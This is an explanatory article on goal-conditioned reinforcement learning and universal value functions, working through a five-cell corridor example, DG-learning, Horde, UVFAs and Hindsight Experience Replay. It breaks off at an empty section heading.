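# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning and universal value functions: how one agent represents many goals

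## Policies and values that take a goal as an input

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent learns to reach many goals and takes the current goal as part of its input. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes a single task beforehand. A goal-conditioned agent might receive the position of a box on a table and the spot where the box should end up, then push the box there. The same agent can push the box to a different spot without new training. The field has developed largely around simulated robots. Most of the benchmark tasks listed in the survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) involve an arm moving an object or a machine travelling to a target position.

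A goal-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions that depends on the agent's goal. A universal value function gives the reward the agent can expect if it pursues any given goal from any given situation. Both extend the standard policy and value function, which are explained first.

### The ordinary problem, with one goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step, the agent observes the state s of its environment and chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). This move is called a transition, and each transition yields a reward r, which is a single number. This setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that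 it chooses action a in state s.

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, is small enough to compute by hand. The agent can move one cell left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. For now, the goal is cell 5. The agent gets a reward of 1 for being in cell 5 and 0 for being in any other cell. The episode (one attempt from start to finish) ends after the agent gets the reward of 1.

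The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from the present onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount γ once for every step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is four steps away counts for 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 now. Murphy (2025), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the discount keeps the return finite when a task has no end and favours agents that reach the goal sooner. He also interprets it as risk, with a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0, the agent cares only about the immediate reward, so cells 1 to 4 all have a value of 0. With γ = 1, all five cells have a value of 1, since the agent can always reach cell 5 eventually, and the values no longer give it any reason to move right rather than left.

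The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. Without the superscript, V and Q here denote the values under the best possible policy. In cell 2 of the corridor, Q(2, right) = 0.9³ = 0.729, because cell 5 is three steps away. Q(2, left) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, because stepping left and back adds two steps. To act well, an agent with these values only needs to take the action with the largest Q.

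The best values satisfy a recursive condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the second term drops out where the episode ends. The equation replaces an endless sum with one reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the transition probabilities are available, one can compute the values by starting from zero everywhere and repeatedly applying the equation to all states. In the corridor, information spreads backwards from the goal one cell per sweep. The first sweep sets V(5) to 1, the second sets V(4) to 0.9, the third sets V(3) to 0.81, and after five sweeps the values are exact.

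Usually the agent does not have the transition probabilities and must learn from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, takes each observed transition and moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The corridor has ten combinations of cell and move, so a table can hold them all. A robot arm's state is continuous, so a table can't list every state. Researchers instead use function approximation, which replaces the table with a function that has adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network. They train it until the two sides of the Bellman equation roughly agree on the available transitions. An update for one state then also changes the estimates for similar states. This is useful, but Murphy warns that Q-learning with a function approximator can diverge.

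Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can learn from transitions produced by any behaviour, including a random walk or a human demonstration. This is possible because its update takes the maximum over next actions, regardless of which one the agent took. On-policy methods need data from the policy they are improving. Offline learning places a different restriction on data, allowing only a fixed set of recorded attempts and no further interaction. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (2023), for example, aims to derive a goal-reaching policy from exploratory trajectories and an estimated model of the dynamics.

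### Adding the goal

Let g be a goal from some goal space G. The reward becomes r(s,a,g), the policy becomes π(a|s,g), and the values become V(s,g) and Q(s,a,g). The transition probabilities do not depend on g. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) emphasizes that the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. For example, a puck slides across a table in the same way whichever target the robot was aiming at.

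In the simplest case the goals are the states themselves, but often a goal concerns only part of the state. In the robot experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the state comprises the angles and velocities of all the joints and the position, rotation and velocity of every object, while the goal is just three numbers, the desired position of one object. A map φ from states to goals extracts the relevant part of the state. Every state s therefore achieves some goal φ(s), which Liu and colleagues call the achieved goal, though it is seldom the desired goal g that the agent is supposed to reach.

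With continuous positions, an exact match almost never happens, so the usual test for success counts the goal as reached when the distance between φ(s) and g is at most a tolerance ε. The tolerance is part of what the goal means. If the corridor's designer sets it to one cell, the command "cell 5" covers cells 4 and 5, the agent may stop a cell short, and the value of cell 1 for that goal rises from 0.6561 to 0.729. Any success test picks out a set of acceptable states in this way, and *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a goal as a set of states.

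The last ingredient is the goal distribution p(g), the probabilities with which goals come up. At the start of each episode a goal comes from p(g) and a starting state from its own distribution, and the goal then stays put until the episode is over. The agent's objective is its return averaged over all of this:

J(π) = average over g from p(g) of E[ r(s₀,a₀,g) + γ r(s₁,a₁,g) + γ² r(s₂,a₂,g) + … ]

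### The corridor with every goal

Any of the five cells can be the goal, φ is the identity, and the tolerance is zero. The discount is 0.9, and being at the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Under the best policy, the agent walks straight to the goal, so V(s,g) = 0.9^d, where d is the number of steps from s to g.

| Agent's cell | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
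| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.6561 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each column is an ordinary value function for one fixed goal, and the five sweeps produced the last one. Each row gives one cell's value for every goal. To act, the agent looks in the column for its current goal and steps to the neighbouring cell with the larger entry. For example, from cell 2 with goal 5, it compares 0.6561 on the left with 0.81 on the right and steps right. The table is symmetric only because the corridor can be walked equally well in both directions, and a one-way door would break the symmetry. When there are too many states and goals to list, a learned function called a universal value function approximator (UVFA) replaces the table.

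Sources differ on when the agent receives the reward, which changes the values. Murphy uses a very similar line of five states with the same discount, but gives the reward of 1 on entering the goal. The state next to the goal is therefore worth 1, rather than 0.9 as in the corridor, and the goal is worth 0 because it is terminal and no further reward follows. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the UVFA, also gives the reward on entry, and ends the pursuit by setting the discount to 0 at the goal.

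### Paying for arrival or charging for delay

A reward of 1 on arrival is one of two common choices. The other is a reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives. Andrychowicz and colleagues use this second reward, and so do Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *ACDC*, a method for robotic manipulation. The value is then a penalty for delay. In the corridor, the value d steps from the goal is −(1 − 0.9^d)/(1 − 0.9), which is 0 at the goal and −1, −1.9, −2.71 and −3.439 at one, two, three and four steps away. With a discount of 1, it would be minus the number of steps.

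The two rewards carry the same information as long as the discount is below 1 and the episode ends on arrival. Let T be the number of steps the agent takes to arrive, which may be random or even infinite. The first reward gives the expected value of γ^T, and the second gives the expected value of −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). At a discount of 0.9, the second value is therefore always −10 times the difference between 1 and the first value. For example, cell 1 with goal 5 has a value of 0.6561 under the first reward and −10 × 0.3439 = −3.439 under the second. Both rewards rank all policies for a given goal in the same order. This equivalence fails when the discount is exactly 1. The first value then becomes the probability of ever arriving, which doesn't distinguish quick routes from slow ones. The second becomes minus the expected number of steps, which is −∞ if there is any chance of never arriving.

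The equivalence also depends on the episode ending. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) defines the objective as an infinite sum in which every step within tolerance of the goal earns a reward of 1. The value then measures discounted time spent at the goal, and goals that are equally easy to reach can have different values. If the corridor used this objective, an agent sent to cell 5 could stay there by pushing against the wall, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent sent to cell 3 has no move that keeps it in place, so it would have to step out and come back, earning 1 every second step for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81), about 5.26.

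A smaller discrepancy is whether the reward depends on the state before or after the action. Andrychowicz and colleagues define the reward using the current state, but their experiments use the state after the action. In the second version, the move that reaches the goal has a reward of 0, so a cell next to the goal has a value of 0 instead of −1. The best behaviour is the same in both versions, but anyone comparing learned values across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

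Both rewards are sparse: every step before success gets the same reward, so an agent that never reaches the goal can't learn from the reward which of its failures came closest. Rewarding the agent with minus its distance to the goal at every step would provide that information, but Liu and colleagues point out that the agent sometimes has to move away from the goal in order to reach it. For example, if the corridor were bent into a horseshoe and distance were measured in a straight line, cell 1 would be close to cell 5, but an agent going from one to the other would first have to move farther away.

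### One decision process over pairs

With the goal distribution fixed, the whole goal-conditioned problem turns out to be an ordinary MDP after all. The trick is to count the goal as part of the state. A state of the new process is a pair (s,g). An action moves s just as before and leaves g alone:

P̃((s′,g′) | (s,g), a) = P(s′|s,a) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise

The new process gives a scalar reward r(s,a,g) at each step, and its starting distribution draws an initial state and a goal. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) describes this construction and notes that an optimal policy for the process over state-goal pairs is also optimal for the original problem, so any existing reinforcement learning algorithm applies.

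For the corridor, the new process has 25 states, one for each entry of the table. They form five separate strips of five, one strip per goal, and no action leads from one strip to another. The reward is 1 at the five pairs where s equals g. If all starting cells and all goals are equally likely, the best achievable objective is the average of the 25 entries, about 0.852. If the goal is always cell 5, it is the average of the last column, about 0.819. The distribution changes the score but not what the best policy does, provided that every goal has some chance of coming up, because the agent can do its best in each strip independently.

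An agent with many goals therefore still maximises a single scalar reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative scalar reward. Rewriting the many-goal problem as a single-reward problem doesn't test this hypothesis, because each goal's reward is already defined.

The construction also leaves out the fact that the strips share their dynamics. An algorithm that treats the 25 pairs as unrelated states will learn five times, once per strip, that moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. Most of what distinguishes goal-conditioned methods is how they use these shared dynamics.

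### Many goals and many objectives

A goal-conditioned agent pursues one goal at a time, whichever it is given, and ignores the others while it does so, unlike a multi-objective agent, which has to weigh several objectives against each other when it chooses its actions.

Suppose that, in the corridor, a designer gives a reward of w for reaching cell 1 and 1 − w for reaching cell 5, and that the episode ends at either. From cell 2, the left end is one step away and worth 0.9w, while the right end is three steps away and worth 0.729(1 − w). The agent should therefore go left whenever w is above roughly 0.45. Someone has to choose w to balance two outcomes that the designer wants at once. The goal-conditioned agent in cell 2 doesn't need this compromise, and on the command "5" it goes right, however often it has practised going to cell 1.

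The goal distribution acts across episodes, unlike the weights w, although the two are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues observe that learning several tasks together means minimising a weighted sum of losses, and that a task's weight can be read as the probability that it occurs. Yet doubling the frequency of goal 5 in training gives the agent no reason to reach cell 1 more slowly, since a policy that takes the goal as an input can be best in every column of the table at once. Goals can compete under function approximation, because a network too small to represent every column well will tend to be more accurate on the frequent goals after training. This competition comes from the network's limited capacity rather than from a conflict between the goals themselves. If the designer also gives the agent w as an input, so that it learns the right behaviour for every weighting, a weighting becomes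 another kind of goal.

Multi-task learning is even broader. Murphy reserves the term for tasks that may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, defining multi-goal learning as the special case in which only the reward functions differ.

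### Who supplies the goals

The mathematics does not specify where G, φ, ε and p(g) come from. In the standard problem, as Colas and colleagues describe it, engineers define the set of goals in advance and supply the reward function for each. Schaul and colleagues say they "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from". They also set aside the question of how to represent goals, and mostly use states as goals.

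Designers decide what counts as achieving each goal before learning begins. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact code, which the policy receives as input, paired with an achievement function, which measures progress. The code 5, for example, has no meaning until a designer specifies that standing in the fifth cell counts as success. Designers normally also give the learning algorithm the achievement function, so it can check whether any state would satisfy any goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees only the rewards for transitions it has experienced.

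Colas and colleagues focus mainly on agents that take over part of the engineers' job by generating their own goals and learning signals. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent must learn to represent goals and judge whether it has met them, as well as to reach them. If its test of success is faulty, it can assign high values to states that pass the test but that nobody intended. Hand-written tests carry the same risk, though an engineer can at least read them.

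## One value function for every state and goal

In 1993, researchers stored the values for many goals in one large table. A 2011 approach used a separate learner for each question, and a 2015 approach used a single network that takes the goal as an input.

### A table of distances

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG-learning, short for "distance to goal". It has no reward function. The designer names a goal state, and the algorithm estimates DG(s,a,g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. This number is 0 if s is already the goal. Otherwise it satisfies a recursive condition much like the Bellman equation:

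DG(s,a,g) = 1 + E[ min over a′ of DG(s′,a′,g) ]

After each move from s to s′, the algorithm shifts its estimate a fraction η of the way towards the right-hand side:

DG(s,a,g) ← DG(s,a,g) + η [ 1 + min over a′ of DG(s′,a′,g) − DG(s,a,g) ]

This is the Q-learning update with a constant 1 in place of the reward, a minimum in place of the maximum, and no discount. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 1, Q is −DG, so DG is likewise infinite if there is any chance of never reaching the goal.

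The main gain over Q-learning comes from what Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, calls all-goals updating. When the agent moves from s to s′, the algorithm updates DG(s,a,g) for every goal g, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. Suppose the corridor agent already has the right distances from cell 4 and now moves from cell 3 to cell 4 on its way to cell 5. With η = 1, the updates from this one move set DG(3, right, g) to the correct number of steps for four goals: 4 for goal 1, 3 for goal 2, 1 for goal 4 and 2 for goal 5. The extra updates prepare the agent for its next goal, though they don't help it reach the current one any sooner.

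Kaelbling reports that DG-learning with all-goals updating learned to reach changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than conventional Q-learning. Its advantage was much smaller when the goal was fixed. This suggests that most of the gain came from reusing each transition for many goals, rather than from storing distances in place of discounted rewards. A Q-table with an extra column for the goal could take the same updates if the designer can compute the reward for every goal. Kaelbling conjectured that DG-learning converges but had no proof.

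The drawback is that the table grows with the square of the number of states. The corridor needs 50 entries, but a grid of 10,000 cells with four moves needs 400 million. To reduce this, Kaelbling stored distances only to nearby states and a few landmarks, and had the agent steer from landmark to landmark. This version ran more than three times as fast and learned faster at first, though it ended up taking somewhat longer routes. In both versions, the agent has to learn each entry separately. If it has learned the way to cell 5 perfectly but has never updated the column for cell 4, it has no estimate for cell 4, even though the two cells are adjacent.

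### One learner per question

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, used many value functions for a broader purpose. They wanted a robot to accumulate knowledge about its surroundings, and proposed to store each piece of knowledge as the answer to a question about the future. "How long until I hit something if I keep driving forward?" is one of these questions. The exact answer is a general value function, which depends on four functions that the designer chooses:

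- the policy π that the agent is supposed to follow;
- the reward r(s), which the calculation adds up along the way;
- the continuation function γ(s), the probability that the calculation continues on arrival in s;
- the terminal reward z(s), which the calculation adds once if it stops in s.

The value is the expected sum of the rewards up to the stopping time, plus the terminal reward. The sum can stop while the robot keeps driving. For the question about hitting something, the policy always drives forward, the reward is 1 per time step, the terminal reward is 0, and γ drops from 1 to 0 when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold. The answer is then the expected number of time steps before the robot reaches an obstacle.

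Reaching a goal is a special case. For cell 5 of the corridor, r is 0 everywhere, z is 1 at cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0 at cell 5 and 0.9 elsewhere. The policy selects the action with the highest current estimate. The resulting value is 0.9^(d−1), where d is the distance to cell 5, because in this formulation the agent receives z when it enters the cell.

Horde assigns a separate learner, which Sutton and colleagues call a demon, to each question. All demons learn simultaneously from one stream of experience, using off-policy methods. In one experiment, a wheeled robot spun at random for 100,000 time steps while eight demons each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor. All eight learned nearly optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so learning eight policies took only four times as much data as learning one.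 In another experiment, the robot drove around a pen at random for about 8.5 hours. A demon trained on the recording then typically turned the robot towards a bright light and drove it straight there.

Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of the architecture's demons in real time on laptop computers. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) recall that their earlier robot demonstration made thousands of accurate predictions, but about only one policy at a time. Demons that share experience do not necessarily share what they learn from it. Each has its own weights, so five corridor goals require five demons, and a sixth goal would require a new demon that learns from scratch.

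### The universal value function approximator

Schaul and colleagues replaced the collection of demons with a single UVFA, V(s,g). Nearby goals usually have similar values, just as nearby states do, and a network can exploit both similarities. They call the function "universal" because it can generalise to any goal in a chosen set. These goals may be states, sets of states, continuous regions or codes for arbitrary reward functions.

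Each goal has its own reward r_g, which is 1 on entering g and 0 otherwise, and its own discount γ_g, which is 0 at g and the ordinary discount elsewhere. The action value is then

Q(s,a,g) = E[ r_g(s,a,s′) + γ_g(s′) · V(s′,g) ]

When the agent enters g, the zero discount removes all later rewards, so the value counts only the first arrival and the environment does not have to end the episode. The same experience can therefore count as finished for one goal and unfinished for another, which lets an agent learn about many goals from one trajectory. If the corridor agent walks from cell 1 to cell 5, it passes through cells 2, 3 and 4, and reaching each cell ends the calculation only for the goal at that cell.

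Schaul and colleagues compared two architectures. The concatenated architecture joins the descriptions of state and goal into one long input and feeds it to a single network, which outputs the value. The two-stream architecture has one network for the state and one for the goal. Each network outputs a short list of n numbers, called an embedding. With x(s) for the state's embedding and y(g) for the goal's, a simple function combines the two into a value, usually the dot product:

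V(s,g) = x₁(s)·y₁(g) + x₂(s)·y₂(g) + … + xₙ(s)·yₙ(g)

If goals are states, the two networks can share their first layers, so what the agent learns about recognising a place as a state also helps it recognise that place as a goal. If every journey takes equally long in both directions, as in the corridor, a single network can process both states and goals.

The two-stream architecture also allows a quicker way of training. The usual way is to adjust both networks together until their combined output matches the known values. Schaul and colleagues instead split the training into two stages:

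1. They arrange the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then find n numbers for each row and n for each column such that the dot products reproduce the table as closely as possible. This is called a low-rank factorisation, and it ignores what the states and goals look like.
2. They train the state network to output each row's numbers when it receives the state, and separately train the goal network to output each column's numbers when it receives the goal.

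The second stage makes the method useful for new goals. A new goal has no column in the table, but the goal network can produce an embedding from the goal's description.

### What the experiments of 2015 found

Most of the tests used small grid mazes. One maze has four rooms, and another, Lava World, has deadly lava cells and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. Schaul and colleagues measured how far the predicted values were from the true ones. They also measured policy quality, which compares the discounted reward the agent would earn by following the learned values with what it would earn by following the true ones, on a scale from 0 for random moves to 1 for optimal behaviour.

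In a Lava World with two rooms of 7 by 7 cells, two-stage training was about ten times faster than training both networks together. In their talk slides, Schaul and colleagues put the speedup at 10 to 100 times. These comparisons assume that the true values are available for training, but an agent learning from rewards doesn't have them.

The next test varied the number of dimensions n. Policy quality reached the optimal level at a low n, while the errors in the values kept shrinking as n grew. Three dimensions were enough to reproduce the broad shape of the values in the four-room maze. One appeared to separate the insides of rooms from their corners, and the other two appeared to identify the room. Schaul and colleagues also hid a growing share of the table's entries, up to about 80%, and found that policy quality at n = 7 declined gradually. The factorisation can estimate the value for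 a state and goal that never occurred together, as long as each has occurred in other pairs.

To test generalization to entirely new goals, the researchers trained on a random half of the states in a one-room Lava World and tested on the other half. Both networks received pixel images of the room, and n was 7. The predictions for the unseen half were good enough to be useful. In a three-room version, an agent that started from the trained embeddings performed well on the new goals after about 1,000 further samples, compared with 100,000 from scratch. Because the training half was random, though, an unseen goal usually had training goals close by.

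A harder test removed that help by placing all the training goals in three rooms of the four-room maze and the test goals in the fourth. The network was trained on the fourth room's cells as states but never as goals, so it had to transfer what it had learned through the layers shared by the two streams. Policy quality was 24%, plus or minus 8 percentage points, which is well above random movement but much closer to random than to optimal. Schaul and colleagues say the policy is likely to reach the test goals.

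They also combined the UVFA with Horde to see whether it could learn from rewards alone. Twelve demons learned values for 12 goals in a three-room Lava World, and their estimates filled the table used in two-stage training. The mean squared error was 0.6 on the 12 training goals and 0.4 on 25 unseen ones. Since error is normally higher on unseen goals, the difference probably reflects which goals happened to be in each group.

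The largest experiment used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Each pellet was a goal, which the network received as a pair of coordinates. The researchers trained 150 demons directly from the screen image and built a UVFA from 29 of them. They then compared its predictions for five other pellets with the values that those pellets' demons had learned. The two sets of value maps looked alike. The paper gives no score for an agent playing with the predicted values, and calls the resulting policies only "decent", based on preliminary evidence.

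Finally, they applied Q-learning directly to the UVFA, without demons, using a random past transition and a random goal for each update. Learning tended to become unstable, so they replaced the dot product with a formula based on the distance between the two embeddings, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. This version learned reasonably well when training covered at least a quarter of the possible pairs, but it never reached optimal quality.

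### How many dimensions the corridor needs

Low-rank factorisation assumes that a few dimensions can capture a large table of values. The corridor's table is small enough to check this assumption exactly.

The smallest n that reproduces a table without error is called its rank. A 5 by 5 table has rank 5 unless its determinant is zero. Subtracting 0.9 times row 2 from row 1 leaves 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. Doing the same with rows 2, 3 and 4, each time using the row below, makes the table triangular, with 0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 and 1 on the diagonal. The determinant is the product of these numbers, 0.19⁴ ≈ 0.0013. Since this is not zero, an exact factorisation needs at least five dimensions. For the same reason, a corridor of 1,000 cells would need 1,000 dimensions.

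Approximations are a different matter. The values for goal 5 under the best fits to the whole table, in the sense of least squared error, are as follows:

| Agent's cell | True value | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.786 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.834 | 0.730 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.834 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.946 |

The one-dimensional fit is fairly accurate, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.1 over the 25 entries, but it is useless for choosing actions for some goals. With one dimension, the value is a product x(s)·y(g), and in the best fit all these factors are positive. Changing the goal therefore multiplies every cell's value by the same positive number, so cell 3 always has the highest value. The agent walks to this middle cell and stays near it, whatever goal it receives. Of the 20 combinations of state and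 goal in which the agent is not yet at its goal, the fit picks the right move in 14 and is undecided in 4, but an agent that starts elsewhere never reaches cell 1 or cell 5.

Adding a second dimension fixes this. The typical error falls to about 0.035, and the values in each column now rise all the way to the goal, so the agent makes the right move in all 20 combinations. Representing the table's values exactly would take five dimensions.

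The agent can still choose good actions when the fit is poor, because it only compares the values of neighbouring cells for one goal at a time. An error doesn't affect this comparison if it raises or lowers a whole column, or stretches the column without changing the order. *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 argument by Dayan and Singh that improving a policy should require only the relative merits of actions.

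In a straight corridor of any length, two-dimensional vectors for the state and goal are enough to guide the agent. Take the score 2gs − s², where s and g are the cell numbers of the state and goal. It is the dot product of (2s, −s²) and (g, 1). It also equals g² − (s − g)², so for any goal it is highest at the goal and falls on both sides. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the higher score therefore takes the shortest route, even though the scores don't resemble discounted rewards. For goal 5, the scores in cells 1 to 5 are 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25. This works because the corridor is a line, and a maze with many branches would generally need more dimensions.

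The best fit to the values may not preserve the order of the actions, as the one-dimensional fit shows. The margin for error also shrinks with distance from the goal. Three steps away, the values of the two neighbouring cells differ by about 0.15. In a longer corridor, 50 steps away, they differ by about 0.001, so a tiny error can send the agent the wrong way.

### Architectures after 2015

Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022) note in *Bilinear Value Networks* that most multi-goal algorithms used a single network that takes the concatenated state and goal as input, rather than the two-stream network. They argue that the 2015 dot product is not expressive enough for complex tasks. In an action-value version, f(s,a)·y(g), the goal's embedding is the same wherever the agent is, but the direction the agent should move often depends on both its position and the goal, for example when an obstacle stands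 between them.

Their alternative also gives the goal network the state: Q(s,a,g) = f(s,a)·y(s,g). In the corridor, this removes the rank problem because each cell has only two actions, so two dimensions can hold both action values exactly for every goal. The difficulty is now in y(s,g), a concatenated network that must learn how every state relates to every goal. The design still shares f(s,a) across goals, which represents the immediate effects of an action.

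Hong and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots, giving it about as many parameters as the concatenated network. They trained it with hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. The design learned from less data than the alternatives in about half of the eight robot-arm tasks and in six of the eight robot-hand tasks, and did about as well in the rest. Its performance dropped as they reduced the number of dimensions from 16 to 8, 4 and 3, but even with 3 it beat the concatenated network. Other ways of dividing the inputs between the two streams, including the 2015 dot product, did worse.

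By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using both architectures, sometimes in one system. Zemtsov and colleagues describe dual goal representations, a method by Park and colleagues (2025) that trains a two-stream value function with a dot product to get the goal's embedding. The embedding describes a goal by how easily the agent can reach it from other states, rather than by its appearance. Park and colleagues found the dot-product values insufficient for deriving a policy, so they trained a separate value function for the policy and used the embedding only as that function's goal input. *DAGR* (2026) follows this pattern. Its dot product has 256 dimensions, while a handful were enough for the 2015 mazes. It feeds an enhanced version of the goal's embedding, along with the state's embedding, into ordinary concatenated networks for the value and the policy, each with three layers of 512 units.

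Zemtsov and colleagues try to get the policy from the dot product after all. When the agent moves from s to s′, the value changes by

V(s′,g) − V(s,g) = y(g) · (x(s′) − x(s))

The goal's embedding is therefore a direction, and an action is good if it moves the state's embedding that way. Zemtsov and colleagues train another network to predict how each action will move the embedding, and raise the probability of actions whose predicted movement lines up with the goal. The method improved overall results on 20 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning. It still trains two action-value networks to keep learning stable, so it doesn't rely on the dot product alone. They also point out that an error that rotates y(g) can reverse the ranking of the actions.

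Other designs build the properties of a distance into the network, or replace the goal's embedding with a description of an arbitrary reward, as successor features do. All of these designs need training data that is informative about many goals, and an agent that rarely reaches its assigned goal collects very little of it.

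## Learning from attempts at other goals

An untrained agent that receives a reward only on reaching its goal has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 3 with cell 5 as its goal, has a limit of two steps, and begins with every value estimate at zero. It moves left twice and ends in cell 1. Both rewards are 0, and so are the estimates for the cells it enters, so the Q-learning update changes nothing, however many times the agent repeats this failure. A reward of −1 per step does change the estimates, but it lowers them for every action the agent tries, so they don't show which direction is right.

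Random moves soon reach the goal in a corridor, but may never reach it in larger spaces. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) considers noisy environments with n-dimensional goals, where the chance of landing within a tolerance ε of a given goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. With six dimensions, halving the tolerance makes success 64 times less likely.

Yet the two moves to the left were the right way to get from cell 3 to cell 1. Hindsight relabelling uses this by treating the attempt as if cell 1 had been the goal.

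### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the standard form of the idea in 2017 as Hindsight Experience Replay (HER). Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent pursues a goal, with some random exploration, and the algorithm stores every transition together with that goal in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
2. For each transition, the algorithm chooses one or more substitute goals, usually from among the states that the agent went on to reach in the same attempt.
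3. It recomputes the reward for each substitute goal and stores a copy of the transition with the new goal and reward.
4. It draws random transitions from the buffer, originals and copies alike, and uses them to update the value estimates with an off-policy method such as Q-learning.

In the corridor, the substitute goal is cell 1. The move from cell 2 to cell 1 now ends at the goal, so with η = 1 the update sets Q(2, left, 1) to 0.9. If the algorithm next draws the move from cell 3 to cell 2, the update sets Q(3, left, 1) to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Both values are correct. If the algorithm draws the two moves in the opposite order, Q(3, left, 1) stays at zero until it draws the move from cell 3 again.

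The updates must be off-policy because the agent made these moves while pursuing cell 5. The algorithm also needs the map φ and a reward function that it can evaluate for any goal. Kaelbling's DG-learning already reused each transition for every goal, but it needed a list of all the goals. HER takes a few goals from each attempt, so it also works when the goals are continuous positions.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing substitute goals: the final state of the attempt, or random states drawn from later in the same attempt, from anywhere in the attempt, or from all of training. Later states from the same attempt worked best, with four or eight substitutes per transition. With four substitutes, 80% of the buffer is relabelled copies. Using more than eight made performance worse because too little of the data then concerned the goals the agent had been given.

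### Flipping bits and moving boxes

The first test was a puzzle in which the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is another string. The reward is −1 for every step until the strings match, and an attempt lasts n steps. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 states. With HER, it solved up to 50 bits. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, so the agent could have practised only a tiny fraction of them as goals. The network had to generalise, although the rule it needed was simple: flip any bit that differs from the goal.

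In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to push a box across a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The learning method, DDPG, trains one network to choose continuous actions and another to estimate their values. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped only a little, and only with sliding. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly, although for the third task the researchers started half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

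HER also helped when every attempt had the same goal, but learning was faster when the goals varied. Agents rewarded according to the distance between object and target failed on all three tasks, with or without HER. Such a reward penalises an agent for moving the box the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch the box. The researchers also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with noise added to the observations, it succeeded in all five.

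The states an agent reaches may be far from the goals its designer cares about. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (Ren, Dong and colleagues, 2019) therefore chooses practice goals from states already reached, favouring those that look easy to reach and lie close to the intended goals. The paper reports that the agent learned robot-arm tasks from much less data than with HER alone. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (Luu and Yoo, 2021) instead favours substitute goals for which the current value estimate has the largest error. Its method needed 2.9 times fewer samples than plain HER across four simulated robot tasks.

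### When an action succeeds by luck

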